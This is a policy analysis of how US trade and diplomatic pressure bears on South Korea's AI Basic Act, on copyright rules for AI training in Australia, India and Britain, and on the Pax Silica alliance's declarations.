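USTR's annual report on foreign trade barriers, published on 31 March 2026, had three more pages on Korea than the previous year's. Its new entry on AI was about government purchasing. In May 2025 the science ministry had accepted bids only from Korean companies for a project to supply advanced chips and cloud services, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*. St. Louis, in *Trump’s Updated “Special Book”*, a critical review of the report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that USTR listed the EU's AI Act as a barrier but criticized Korea's AI policy over government purchasing. Neither account mentions a complaint about the AI Basic Act's safety duties.

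The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration is almost friendly towards the law. In its guide, the agency calls the law flexible, contrasts it with the EU's "more prescriptive" approach and tells American companies that Korea "remains attractive". It advises them to prepare their labels and risk plans before they enter the market. The agency therefore probably does not want the US government to fight the law.

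American industry groups have put more effort into stopping platform regulation. In comments to USTR in October 2025, CCIA (2025) listed "asymmetric platform regulation" first among barriers to American digital exports worldwide. In a letter to Greer the following March, ACT | The App Association (2026), which represents app developers, wrote that Korea had paused its stricter platform bills after American objections but was quietly advancing another, and that passing it would be a "direct violation" of the fact sheet. That is a strong term for a breach of a political commitment, and a lobby group might one day make the same argument against an AI rule.

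The table separates the disputes that American officials and companies have pursued most actively.

| Subject | American complaint | Korean response |
|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing of AI chips and cloud services | Korea excluded American bidders in May 2025 | An official said the project had special circumstances |
| Platform regulation | New rules would be intrusive | Paused some bills, according to ACT; another was advancing |
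| Network usage fees | American services would have to pay Korean internet providers | No law to enforce the fees has passed |
| Map and location data | Korea had approved no exports by the end of 2025 | Approved Google's request in February 2026, with conditions |
| Cloud security | New rules might require separate physical networks for most public data | Promised further consultation |
| Encryption in public networks | Korea certifies only Korean algorithms, not the international standard | Promised further consultation |

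The official's explanation of the chip project comes from Asia Business Daily's *What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea’s Digital Barriers*. Lee's office rejected the wider charge of discrimination in April and said it stood by the November promise, according to The Korea Times. The trade ministry responded more mildly to the USTR report, offering to keep consulting Washington, according to *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns* (Lee, 2026).

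Some of these disputes could affect AI companies. A ban on exporting map data makes it harder to offer an AI travel assistant, for instance, and a cloud security rule may prevent Korean ministries from using an American model. But Korea could concede every dispute in the table and still require OpenAI to assess whether its next model is dangerous.

### The law before and after the deal

The AI Basic Act leaves many details to an enforcement decree, where a quiet concession would be easiest to make. The ministry circulated a draft in September 2025 and formally published one on 12 November, two days before the fact sheet. On 24 December it announced that it would keep the decree largely as drafted. It rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement and a pause in fines, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025).

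| Provision | Before the fact sheet | When the law took effect | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for large models (Article 32) | Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Same threshold | A bill would add state control of high-risk models |
| High-impact AI (Articles 33–35) | Ministry promised examples and guidelines | Guidelines published | Ministry is revising the guidelines |
| Local representative | Rules in the November draft | Clarified that a fine for defying an order can trigger the duty | No change announced |
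| Fines and investigations | September draft raised a possible grace period | Suspended for at least a year | Grace period ends in January 2027; employers want an extension |
| Labels on AI output | Required | Required, with flexible methods inside a service | Bills would exempt simple edits and divide duties between companies |

Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* singles out the change to the representative rule in the final decree. The change directly concerns foreign companies, but it looks more like a clarification than a concession, since it spells out when a company that has defied the ministry needs a representative.

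The ministry had the idea for the grace period, which would be a more valuable concession, before the fact sheet existed. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* traces it to the September draft, which cited confusion and the burden on companies. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, written for an association of privacy professionals before the law took effect, argues that the government deliberately weakened the law to help the domestic AI industry. It quotes ministry documents describing the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also renamed the law's oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which IAPP takes as a sign that growth had become the priority.

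A first set of amendments to the law took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), they direct public bodies to consider AI products first when making purchases. They also provide support for people who have difficulty using AI. Neither change relaxes a safety duty.

Korean legislators do not seem afraid to legislate on AI. Between 22 June and 3 August they introduced nine more bills to amend the law, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One, from the conservative legislator Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. A third would extend the high-impact rules to AI that assigns work to employees. Other bills would help companies, for example by removing the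 labelling requirement when AI has only corrected a picture's colours.

The government is less eager to add rules. On 6 November its AI strategy committee decided to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence, which the act does not cover (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

### Whether American pressure changed the law

The United States had leverage over Korea, but there is little sign that it used that leverage against the AI Basic Act. The known American complaints about Korean AI policy concern public purchasing. The decree's main safety threshold stayed the same through the negotiations, and six weeks after the fact sheet, the ministry turned down requests to suspend the law's duties. Korean companies' objections are enough to explain the grace period.

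The two governments had announced the outline of their trade deal in July 2025, so the officials who wrote the September draft already knew that the US government was watching Korean digital policy. They may have kept the law mild partly to avoid a dispute with the United States. But small fines and a threshold matching the American one also fit the ministry's openly stated aim of promoting Korean AI.

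The map decision is better evidence of American influence. USTR had complained about Korea's restrictions on transferring location data, the fact sheet included a commitment to ease them, and Korea approved Google's request about three months later. If ACT is right about the platform bills, Korea also made concessions on them after American objections. Korea seems to have yielded on the digital rules that Washington singled out but kept the AI law, which Washington had not singled out.

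Washington might take more interest if the law became stricter. Kim Sung-won's bill could give the state power over an American frontier model, and suspending the model would cost its developer far more than a $20,000 fine. For now, the pressure comes from inside Korea. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, the main employers' group, asked the government to extend the grace period because important standards were still unsettled. In a survey presented in January, only 2% of 101 start-ups said they had a plan for complying and were working on it.

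According to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026), the ministry hopes to finish its new guidelines on high-impact AI in January 2027, when the grace period is due to end, but has given itself until the middle of the year. If the guidelines are not ready when the grace period ends, companies could face fines under standards that the ministry is still rewriting. That would give the ministry a domestic reason to extend the grace period, regardless of what the US government wants.

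## Copyright and AI training in Australia, India and the United Kingdom

American officials and companies mostly left South Korea's AI law alone, but many want to influence other countries' copyright law. AI developers copy enormous numbers of texts, pictures and recordings to train a model, and copyright usually lets the owner of a work control copying. Australia, India and the United Kingdom have each had to decide whether developers need the owner's permission. The US government and American AI companies want foreign governments to allow training, while American publishers and record companies want them to protect owners. Almost any decision is therefore likely to anger one group of Americans.

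### Exception, permission or compulsory payment

A government can create a training exception, which lets developers use copyrighted works without permission or payment. Lawyers often call this a text and data mining exception. Some versions let copyright owners opt out, usually in a form that software can read.

A government can instead require developers to negotiate permission with the novelist or the publisher, who may name a price or refuse. Under a compulsory licence, the law gives every developer permission and sets a royalty, so the novelist earns something but cannot refuse. Extended collective licensing is a compromise between these two options. It allows an organization that represents many songwriters to license the songs of others who never joined it, though they can usually opt out.

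Copyright law applies country by country. If a company trains a model in Oregon on an Australian novel, American law largely determines whether the copying is legal. A strict Australian law therefore does little to keep Australian books out of American models, but it affects where companies train their models. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK government expects most training to happen in the countries with the most permissive rules.

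### Why Americans disagree

Authors, publishers and media companies have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in American courts for using their work in training, according to CTV News' *U.S. urges G20 countries to allow AI training on creators' work*. The developers say training is legal, relying mainly on fair use, an American doctrine under which judges decide case by case whether someone may use a work without permission. A foreign law that made developers pay for such work would add to their costs and could give American plaintiffs a model to cite.

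The US government supports the developers in court. According to *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the government warned in a filing that American AI development could slow, and foreign competitors could gain, if courts made developers obtain licences for training. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the government asked Congress in a policy paper to leave fair use to the courts, but also to consider letting rights holders "collectively negotiate compensation from AI providers".

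Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina on 2 September 2026 to recognize "fair use" or "fair dealing" in AI development, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Lutnick urges G20 countries to allow AI training for innovation* (2026). Australia, India and Britain have fair dealing, which is narrower than fair use and covers only certain purposes, such as research or criticism. The ministers' joint statement has a section on intellectual property policies for AI, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Australia, India and Britain all belong to the G20, but Lutnick's appeal was general, which makes it weaker evidence of pressure than a demand about one country's law.

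American rights holders have lobbied against letting developers train on copyrighted material without permission. In October the News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents American publishers, and about 60 other organizations wrote to the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, to oppose the idea. The signatories included the Recording Industry Association of America and the Authors Guild, and only a few were Australian. They told Albanese that the United States "does not allow unfettered use" of copyrighted material for training. American courts have not settled how much use the law allows, and the US government is arguing for a much more permissive interpretation.

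American AI developers and rights holders both have reason to oppose some compulsory licences. Under these licences, developers would have to pay for works they hope to use for free in the United States, and rights holders could not refuse to license their works.

### Australia reopens the question

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, asked for views on a possible training exception. The government ruled one out on 26 October, according to the law firm Simpsons' *Australian Government rules out text and data mining exception for AI training*. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said "we will not be entertaining a text and data mining exception", as quoted in Information Age's *Govt rules out AI copyright exemption for tech giants*. The recording industry's association, ARIA (2025), thanked her for the decision.

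The decision did not settle what to adopt instead of an exception. *Copyright and AI* (Milicevic and Giles, 2025) describes three options: a compulsory licence, a licence run by collecting societies (organizations that gather royalties for their members), or voluntary deals. Until the law changes, a company generally needs permission to train AI on Australian works in Australia.

By July 2026, Anthropic and other AI companies were offering Australia the prospect of billions of dollars of investment in data centres in return for a change to its copyright law, and the governing Labor Party was divided, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Australia AI copyright fight*. The companies also proposed a fund for creative workers. So (2026) reported in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* that Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia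 before it listed on the stock market.

Albanese seemed to refuse. In a speech covered by AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026), he said no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news "without the artist's control", including control over the price.

Two months later, on 15 September, the independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation documents that were hard to reconcile with that pledge. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes the two options in them. The first would let a developer that had signed deals with enough rights companies train on any other Australian material that its owners had not digitally protected. For example, a developer that had paid several large publishers could use a self-published poet's work without contacting her. The second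 was a form of extended collective licensing. Under both, creators who did not want their work used would have to opt out. Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokeswoman, called the plan a training exception "with an opt-out bolted on". The government said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, reportedly met Australian officials that week and said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training models in Australia until it could get past the copyright barriers. Dean Ormston, head of the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, accused AI companies of using their size to press governments into giving up creators' right to payment "one country at a time".

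Anthropic's conduct suggests that the companies' leverage has limits. In the same week, Information Age reported that Anthropic had signed its first Australian data centre deal, for part of a proposed $32 billion site in Queensland, although copyright law had not changed. Anthropic is expected to run its models there but not train them unless the law is relaxed. Australia can therefore get some of the investment without changing the law, though perhaps less than if it did.

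The US government does not appear to have publicly asked Australia to change its copyright law. Trade Representative Greer said in April that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from Australia, among others, but that is too vague to count as a demand about AI training. When Lutnick gave his G20 speech, two weeks before the leak, the companies had already been making offers for months. Those offers and the Australian government's own wish for data centres explain its second thoughts better than trade pressure does.

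By November the Australian government was considering "some sort of conditional approval", according to Anthropic's evidence to a parliamentary committee, quoted in The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). Anthropic described this as close to a conditional authorization written into law. Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator, said the proposals could make Australia a copyright "tax haven" for AI companies. He prefers negotiated licences or a court ruling and has warned of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). Such a challenge would probably invoke the constitution's rule that the federal government may acquire property only on just terms. No bill appears to have been published.

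### India's compulsory licence

On 8 December 2025, India's industry department, DPIIT, released a working paper titled "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment", which proposed a mandatory blanket licence for AI training. Developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access and would owe royalties set under the law, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. They would pay only once they launched a product commercially, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025). Copyright holders could not stop developers from training on these works, and they would earn nothing from a model that remained a research project.

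The department acted because Indian law has no clear exception for AI training, which creates legal risk for both developers and creators, as the Takshashila Institution's *DPIIT's attempt at bridging AI training and copyright* (2025) explains. The committee behind the paper rejected both the free exception that large technology companies preferred and the voluntary licensing that creators preferred, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk in *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

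A compromise like this can easily lack strong supporters. In February 2026 Nasscom, India's technology industry association, asked the government not to intervene while a market for training licences was still developing. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents film, music and publishing interests, quotes Nasscom with approval. The coalition says India has not moved forward with the licence after "overwhelming opposition from the US Government, the creative community and the technology sector".

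That sentence is the most direct evidence that the US government objected to the Indian plan, but it comes from a lobby group that opposes compulsory licences and was trying to persuade Australia not to adopt one. The group had a reason to exaggerate how isolated India was, and it does not cite a US document or say when officials objected. If the claim is right, the Trump administration opposed a scheme that would have paid American authors. That is plausible because most of the large developers that would have had to pay are also American.

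The licence is now stalled. The committee promised a second paper within two months of the first, but in October 2026 members said it had still not appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). India has not adopted the licence and does not seem to have formally withdrawn it.

The second paper was due in February 2026, the same month India and the United States issued a joint statement on trade. CCIA classes that statement as a framework deal, so it could not oblige India to drop the licence. The timing suggests that US pressure may have stopped the work, but opposition from India's own technology industry could have done so alone, and Nasscom objected that same month.

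The United States had a good deal of leverage over India by then and has gained more since. In July it was proposing a 12.5% tariff on Indian goods over forced labour. India replied that USTR had shown no causal link between Indian policy and harm to American commerce, according to IANS's *India says USTR failed to prove trade harm* (2026). In November USTR proposed further tariffs, with a lower ceiling if India concludes an agreement on reciprocal trade. Both cases give India a reason to avoid new disputes, though neither is about copyright.

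That month, at least three senior USTR officials met several Indian ministries in New Delhi to discuss intellectual property, AI, financial services and the protection of regulatory data, such as the test results that drug companies submit for approval. Business Standard's *AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda* (2026) reports that the intellectual property meetings were with DPIIT, the department that wrote the licensing paper, and that the "creative economy" was also on the agenda. It does not mention any discussion of the licence.

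An Indian commerce ministry official said the meetings were separate from the formal negotiations on a bilateral trade agreement, whose first phase mainly concerns goods, other barriers to trade, and economic security. The US embassy described the meetings as part of "advancing bilateral trade discussions", and Business Standard reports that Washington regards the issues as barriers to American companies that India needs to address with or without a trade deal. The trade economist Biswajit Dhar told the newspaper that such informal talks often guide what the formal ones will cover. Even if the meetings are separate from the formal negotiations, they could lead to a clause on AI and copyright in a later phase of the agreement.

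### Britain drops its opt-out

Britain started closer to what the developers wanted. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation with four options and said it preferred a broad copyright exception for training, with an opt-out and some transparency duties. Under that option, a newspaper would have had to opt out to keep its articles from being used for training.

Only 3% of respondents to the UK consultation supported the opt-out exemption, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Many of the 11,520 responses were based on template letters from campaigning organizations, so the figure reflects how well the creative industries had organized, in addition to what people thought. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked the option because they considered it more restrictive than other countries' rules.

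The opposition also had allies in the House of Lords, which held up a data bill over the issue in 2025 until the government agreed to publish a report and an economic impact assessment by 18 March 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright and AI* (2026). The government dropped its preference for the opt-out on the day it published the report. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said the government "no longer has a preferred option".

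Besides the consultation, the UK government cited uncertainty about whether changing the law would attract much investment in AI development and how an exception would affect the growing market for licences. It decided not to regulate that market for now, but to gather more evidence and work with industry on greater transparency about training data. It has not ruled out a narrower exception for particular uses and is waiting to see what happens in other countries, including the United States, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI and copyright*.

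The government did not cite American trade interests in its published explanation for changing its mind. Nor did newspapers report copyright among Washington's grievances when it suspended its technology deal with Britain in December 2025. American officials may have raised copyright privately, but if they did, the government moved away from what they wanted. An American ruling on fair use could well influence British policy more than a trade demand would, because it would settle whether developers can train on copyrighted work without paying in the country where most of them already work.

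Britain still has no broad exception for commercial training, and Burnham's government does not appear to have chosen a new option.

### How much domestic rights holders explain

| | Australia | India | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier position | No training exception (October 2025) | Compulsory licence with royalties (December 2025) | Exception with an opt-out (December 2024) |
| Main opposition | Rights holders, to the options leaked in 2026 | Rights holders and technology companies | Rights holders, and some developers who wanted a freer rule |
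| Known US government role | General appeal at the G20 | The same appeal, reported opposition to the licence, and talks on AI and copyright-related issues | General appeal at the G20 |
| Latest known position | Considering conditional permission to train | No decision | No preferred option |

Pressure from organized rights holders best explains why the British government abandoned its own proposal. They dominated the consultation and had support in the Lords. The government's doubts about investment made it easier to give way.

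Organized domestic opposition explains only part of what happened in Australia. Musicians, authors and publishers were well organized when the government ruled out an exception in 2025, and still were when it considered something similar a year later. By then, AI companies had offered investment that ministers wanted. In November APRA AMCOS and its allies began a campaign called "Not theirs to take", with a petition and letters to members of parliament. The campaign's results will give a better idea of whether domestic opposition can outweigh the offer of data centres.

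In India, the committee rejected the voluntary licensing that rights holders wanted. Its proposal then stalled because both rights holders and technology companies disliked it. If the coalition's account is right, American opposition strengthened resistance that was already succeeding.

Many governments that faced less visible American pressure have also hesitated to weaken copyright for AI training. The Digital Creators Coalition lists Chile, Colombia and Hong Kong, along with Britain, as places that considered it and then declined. The EU, the United States, Japan and China have gone further. *Global Copyright Risks for AI Training* (2025) finds that they are converging on some kind of copyright exception but disagree about how it should work.

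### The three-step test

International copyright treaties limit all these choices except voluntary permission. The main ones are the Berne Convention, which dates from 1886, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) and the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996. Each contains a version of the three-step test. A country may make an exception to copyright only:

1. in certain special cases,
2. where it does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and
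3. where it does not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author or rights holder.

An exception has to pass every step of the test. The United States failed it in 2000, when a WTO panel ruled on a law that let many bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. The panel found that the law covered most such businesses, which made it hard to treat them as a special case. It also said that normal exploitation includes ways of earning money that are likely to become important, even if copyright owners do not use them yet. Congress left the law in place, and the United States paid compensation for a time.

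A training exception limited to university research would pass more easily than one covering every commercial developer and every kind of work. The second step is the hardest for a broad exception to pass. If publishers can sell training licences, letting developers train for free deprives them of those sales. News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories therefore stress that voluntary licensing markets are growing fast. But APRA AMCOS complains that no major AI platform has asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. A developer could cite this as evidence that there is no market to harm. APRA AMCOS could reply that developers have little reason to buy licences while they expect the law to change.

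Supporters of an exception can also argue that a model mostly learns patterns from a novel and does not give readers a substitute for it. That argument is weaker for a model that writes competing novels or songs. No WTO panel appears to have ruled on AI training.

An opt-out makes an exception less harsh but creates another legal problem. Under the Berne Convention, authors must not have to complete formalities, such as registration, to enjoy their rights. A rule that lets companies use a photographer's work unless she adds a digital marker looks a lot like a formality. A government could answer that she has copyright either way and that the marker only determines whether one exception applies. The EU has had an opt-out since 2019 and has not lost a WTO case over it.

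A compulsory licence is more likely to pass the third step because it pays owners. The diplomats who added the test to the Berne Convention in 1967 concluded that fair payment could keep photocopying by companies from being unreasonably harmful. But payment does not remove a conflict with normal exploitation, which the second step forbids. The convention expressly allows compulsory licences for some broadcasting and music recordings but does not mention AI training, so India would have to rely on the general test to defend a licence covering every kind of work. Paying only after a commercial launch would make the licence harder to defend, because some authors would get nothing.

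Australia is also bound by its free trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2005, which contains its own version of the test. The Digital Creators Coalition argues that the leaked options would breach it. It adds that a fund only for Australian creators would violate national treatment, the duty to treat American rights holders the same as local ones. The second objection is strong if developers also trained on American songs but only Australian songwriters were paid. The government could avoid it by opening the fund to foreigners, but that would leave less for Australians.

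Only a government can bring such a case, and the US government would find that awkward. If it argued that an Australian exception broke the three-step test, Australia could ask how American fair use passes. If it challenged India's licence, India could reply that developers would at least pay there, whereas the US government wants to let them train for free at home. The United States is therefore more likely to object to such rules in trade talks, where it does not have to defend its own law before a panel.

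## Pax Silica and regulatory independence

Outside trade talks, American officials can also press allies to regulate AI lightly. Since December 2025 the State Department has been building Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from mines and chip factories to power plants and data centres. Its declarations set no tariff rates and are not legally binding. But one of them puts growth ahead of strict AI regulation, and most members rely on American companies for advanced chips, cloud services and AI models, which gives Washington leverage that does not depend on tariffs.

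### Who belongs and what members gain

The first Pax Silica summit took place in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, lists the founding group as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Australia. Taiwan, the EU and Canada had guest status. India joined in February 2026.

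The group added nine parties at a second summit on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), or ten by Digital Policy Alert's count. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that the EU was among them and that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, expected the group to reach 24 countries that week.

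The main aim of Pax Silica is to reduce reliance on China, particularly for rare earths and other minerals that chipmakers need, so many Indian commentators took it for a semiconductor club. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, points out that the State Department had always presented Pax Silica as more about AI than chips.

Members hope for investment and a place among the suppliers that American companies trust. The Lithuanian government has published what appears to be the founding declaration, which supports "a shared and trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors". When the EU joined, the European Commission cited more resilient chip supplies and new opportunities for European business (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

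The United States has offered little money so far. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for an AI system to check cargo, starting in Panama. A single advanced chip factory can cost more than $10 billion, so the fund is unlikely to be the main reason countries join.

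### The June declaration on AI policy

A separate declaration from the June summit bears most directly on AI rules. Nearly three dozen countries, more than belonged to Pax Silica itself, signed it and committed themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

Helberg had used similar language in February at India's signing ceremony in New Delhi. He said both countries were affirming a "pro-innovation approach" to AI and would counter efforts that might constrain technological progress, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026).

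A government that signed the June declaration could still argue that a safety test is compatible with growth. If it required developers to check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it could say that one disaster would do more economic damage than years of testing. American officials could reply that the government had promised to avoid strict rules. They could also later restate that promise in stronger terms, as Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, did with the EU's framework deal.

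Membership in Pax Silica has not stopped governments from asking for stricter rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The Commission had signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU three months earlier. Its support for mandatory testing is good evidence that it did not regard membership as a promise not to regulate frontier models, although a joint appeal is a much smaller step than enforcing a law against an American developer.

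The founding members' actions also suggest that Pax Silica has not determined their AI policies. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect six weeks after the group's first summit. Britain began postponing its AI bill before Pax Silica existed.

### What the San Francisco Declaration contains

On 15 November 2026 the United States tried to give the group a wider role. At a retreat that Helberg convened, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a "shared endeavour", according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

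The declaration's two main definitions are very broad. According to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the State Department's text, "sensitive technologies" include software, materials and technical knowledge, as well as the components, raw materials and manufacturing methods needed to produce them. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, transport, logistics, communications, energy systems and digital platforms.

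An AI model would probably count as a sensitive technology under this definition, because it consists of software and the results of technical knowledge. That could matter to a safety regulator, because one purpose of the declaration is to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). If a Korean regulator demanded the weights of an American model, a US official might object that copying them to a government computer made theft easier. Korea could answer that a lawful demand is not an unauthorised transfer, and could offer to examine the weights on the developer's own machines. The US objection would be most persuasive if the regulator had poor security.

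The signatories also proposed five working groups:

- policy frameworks that promote innovation
- the use of advanced AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure industrial hubs
- the security and resilience of technology

The innovation group is the most likely to discuss AI regulation. Suppose Australia planned to require safety tests before a model's release. American officials could raise objections in the group before Australia published a draft, much as the agreements on reciprocal trade let them comment on a partner's plans. Australia could ignore the objections and might persuade other members to adopt the same requirement, but the discussions could also cause regulatory chill.

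The declaration creates no common list of controlled technologies and no binding restrictions on exports to China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) likewise reports that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Its effect will depend on what the working groups produce and whether governments put the groups' conclusions into national law.

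### The European objections

EU governments were worried about Pax Silica well before the San Francisco meeting. In March, France delayed the Commission's authority to negotiate EU membership. It feared that the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests and objected to its US-centred governance, according to Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission*. Some governments also thought Washington might try to divide the member states and asked for a firmer reference to European unity, as Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports. But on 3 June the member states' ambassadors approved EU membership without discussion (Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026)).

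The fear of division had a recent basis in a plan the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which sorted countries into groups with different access to advanced AI chips. Poland would have faced limits that Germany would not, giving a company choosing between the two a reason to build a large data centre in Germany. The Trump administration withdrew the plan before it took effect.

The new declaration revived these concerns. Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the wording on superintelligence and risks to their regulatory autonomy. According to 凤凰网, which relays more of the Euronews report, some governments wanted objective criteria for what counted as sensitive technology or critical infrastructure. They feared that without such criteria, Washington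 could cite supply-chain security to make allies adopt new technology restrictions.

The dispute over superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people, was partly about the AI Act. The Trump administration wanted to use the term in the declaration, but the act has no such category and regulates AI systems and general-purpose models. The Commission therefore asked for a note explaining that the EU understood superintelligence to mean artificial intelligence. Without the note, someone might have argued that the declaration's promises concerned a new technology outside the act. A European court would probably have rejected that argument, because a political declaration cannot amend EU law, but the argument could still have complicated negotiations.

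The signed text includes a footnote stating that, for some participants, superintelligence means artificial intelligence. That meets the Commission's request. The definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure are still broad, so the governments that wanted objective criteria seem to have gained less.

The EU did not sign in San Francisco. On 11 November, its member states authorised the Commission to negotiate, but it did not receive a mandate to sign in time. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign later that week. It is unclear whether any of them has signed.

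If the EU does sign, it will keep its legal power to enforce the AI Act. According to Tao, the Commission described even the founding declaration as a political statement that is not legally binding. But Washington may link the EU's membership to other disputes. The news site Brussels Report noted that Puzder's statement welcoming the EU when it joined in June also mentioned the transatlantic trade framework.

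### Dependence on American technology

A tariff makes an ally's exports more expensive. Withholding technology would hurt people and companies inside the allied country, such as a hospital whose diagnostic software sends each scan to an American model. The damage would depend on what Washington withheld.

| What the ally relies on | Likely effect of losing access | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
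| Advanced chips | New data centres stall | Installed chips keep working |
| Cloud services | Companies and ministries lose running systems and perhaps data | Local copies and domestic providers |
| Models reached through an API | Products built on them stop working at once | Switching to another developer or a downloaded model |
| Early access for safety testing | Testers see a model only after its release | Testing the public version |

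The United States can use some of this leverage quickly. It can tighten export rules without the public investigation that Section 301 requires. Sometimes a request is enough, as when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from Britain's testing institute. American rules can also apply inside other countries without their governments' agreement, as November's limits on Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad do.

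The United States is unlikely to cut off an ally completely, because that would be expensive for the United States too. A tariff raises revenue, but an export ban costs American companies sales and encourages their customers to find other suppliers. Delaying chip deliveries or access to new models would be less expensive and harder to identify as punishment, since a delay could have an ordinary commercial or security explanation.

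Critics of Pax Silica think membership will deepen this dependence. Tao reports in Global Times that French sceptics have called it an attempt to "colonize Europe". Ding Chun, director of a centre for European studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Tao that European countries might face American restrictions on their own chip and AI equipment and have to buy more American technology. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in discouraging Europeans from joining, but the risk Ding describes is real for a country that replaces domestic or Chinese suppliers with only American ones.

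Members can find a reason to avoid that outcome in the initiative's own language. The founding declaration calls for "reducing excessive dependencies", and Helberg rejected "weaponised dependency" when India joined, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). Although he was speaking about supply chains, and the group was formed largely to counter China, a European or Indian minister could use the same principle to justify buying domestic cloud services. Washington might not accept the comparison, since USTR has already listed Canada's plans for a sovereign cloud as a trade barrier.

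Supporters can reply that the dependence is mutual. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the initiative as an attempt to build a coalition to compete with China, which the United States could not do alone. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Germany supplies precision components and industrial equipment. If Washington drove these countries away, American chip designers would suffer too. Members also keep the right to pass their own laws, so they may gain business and a say in the working groups while giving up little legal freedom.

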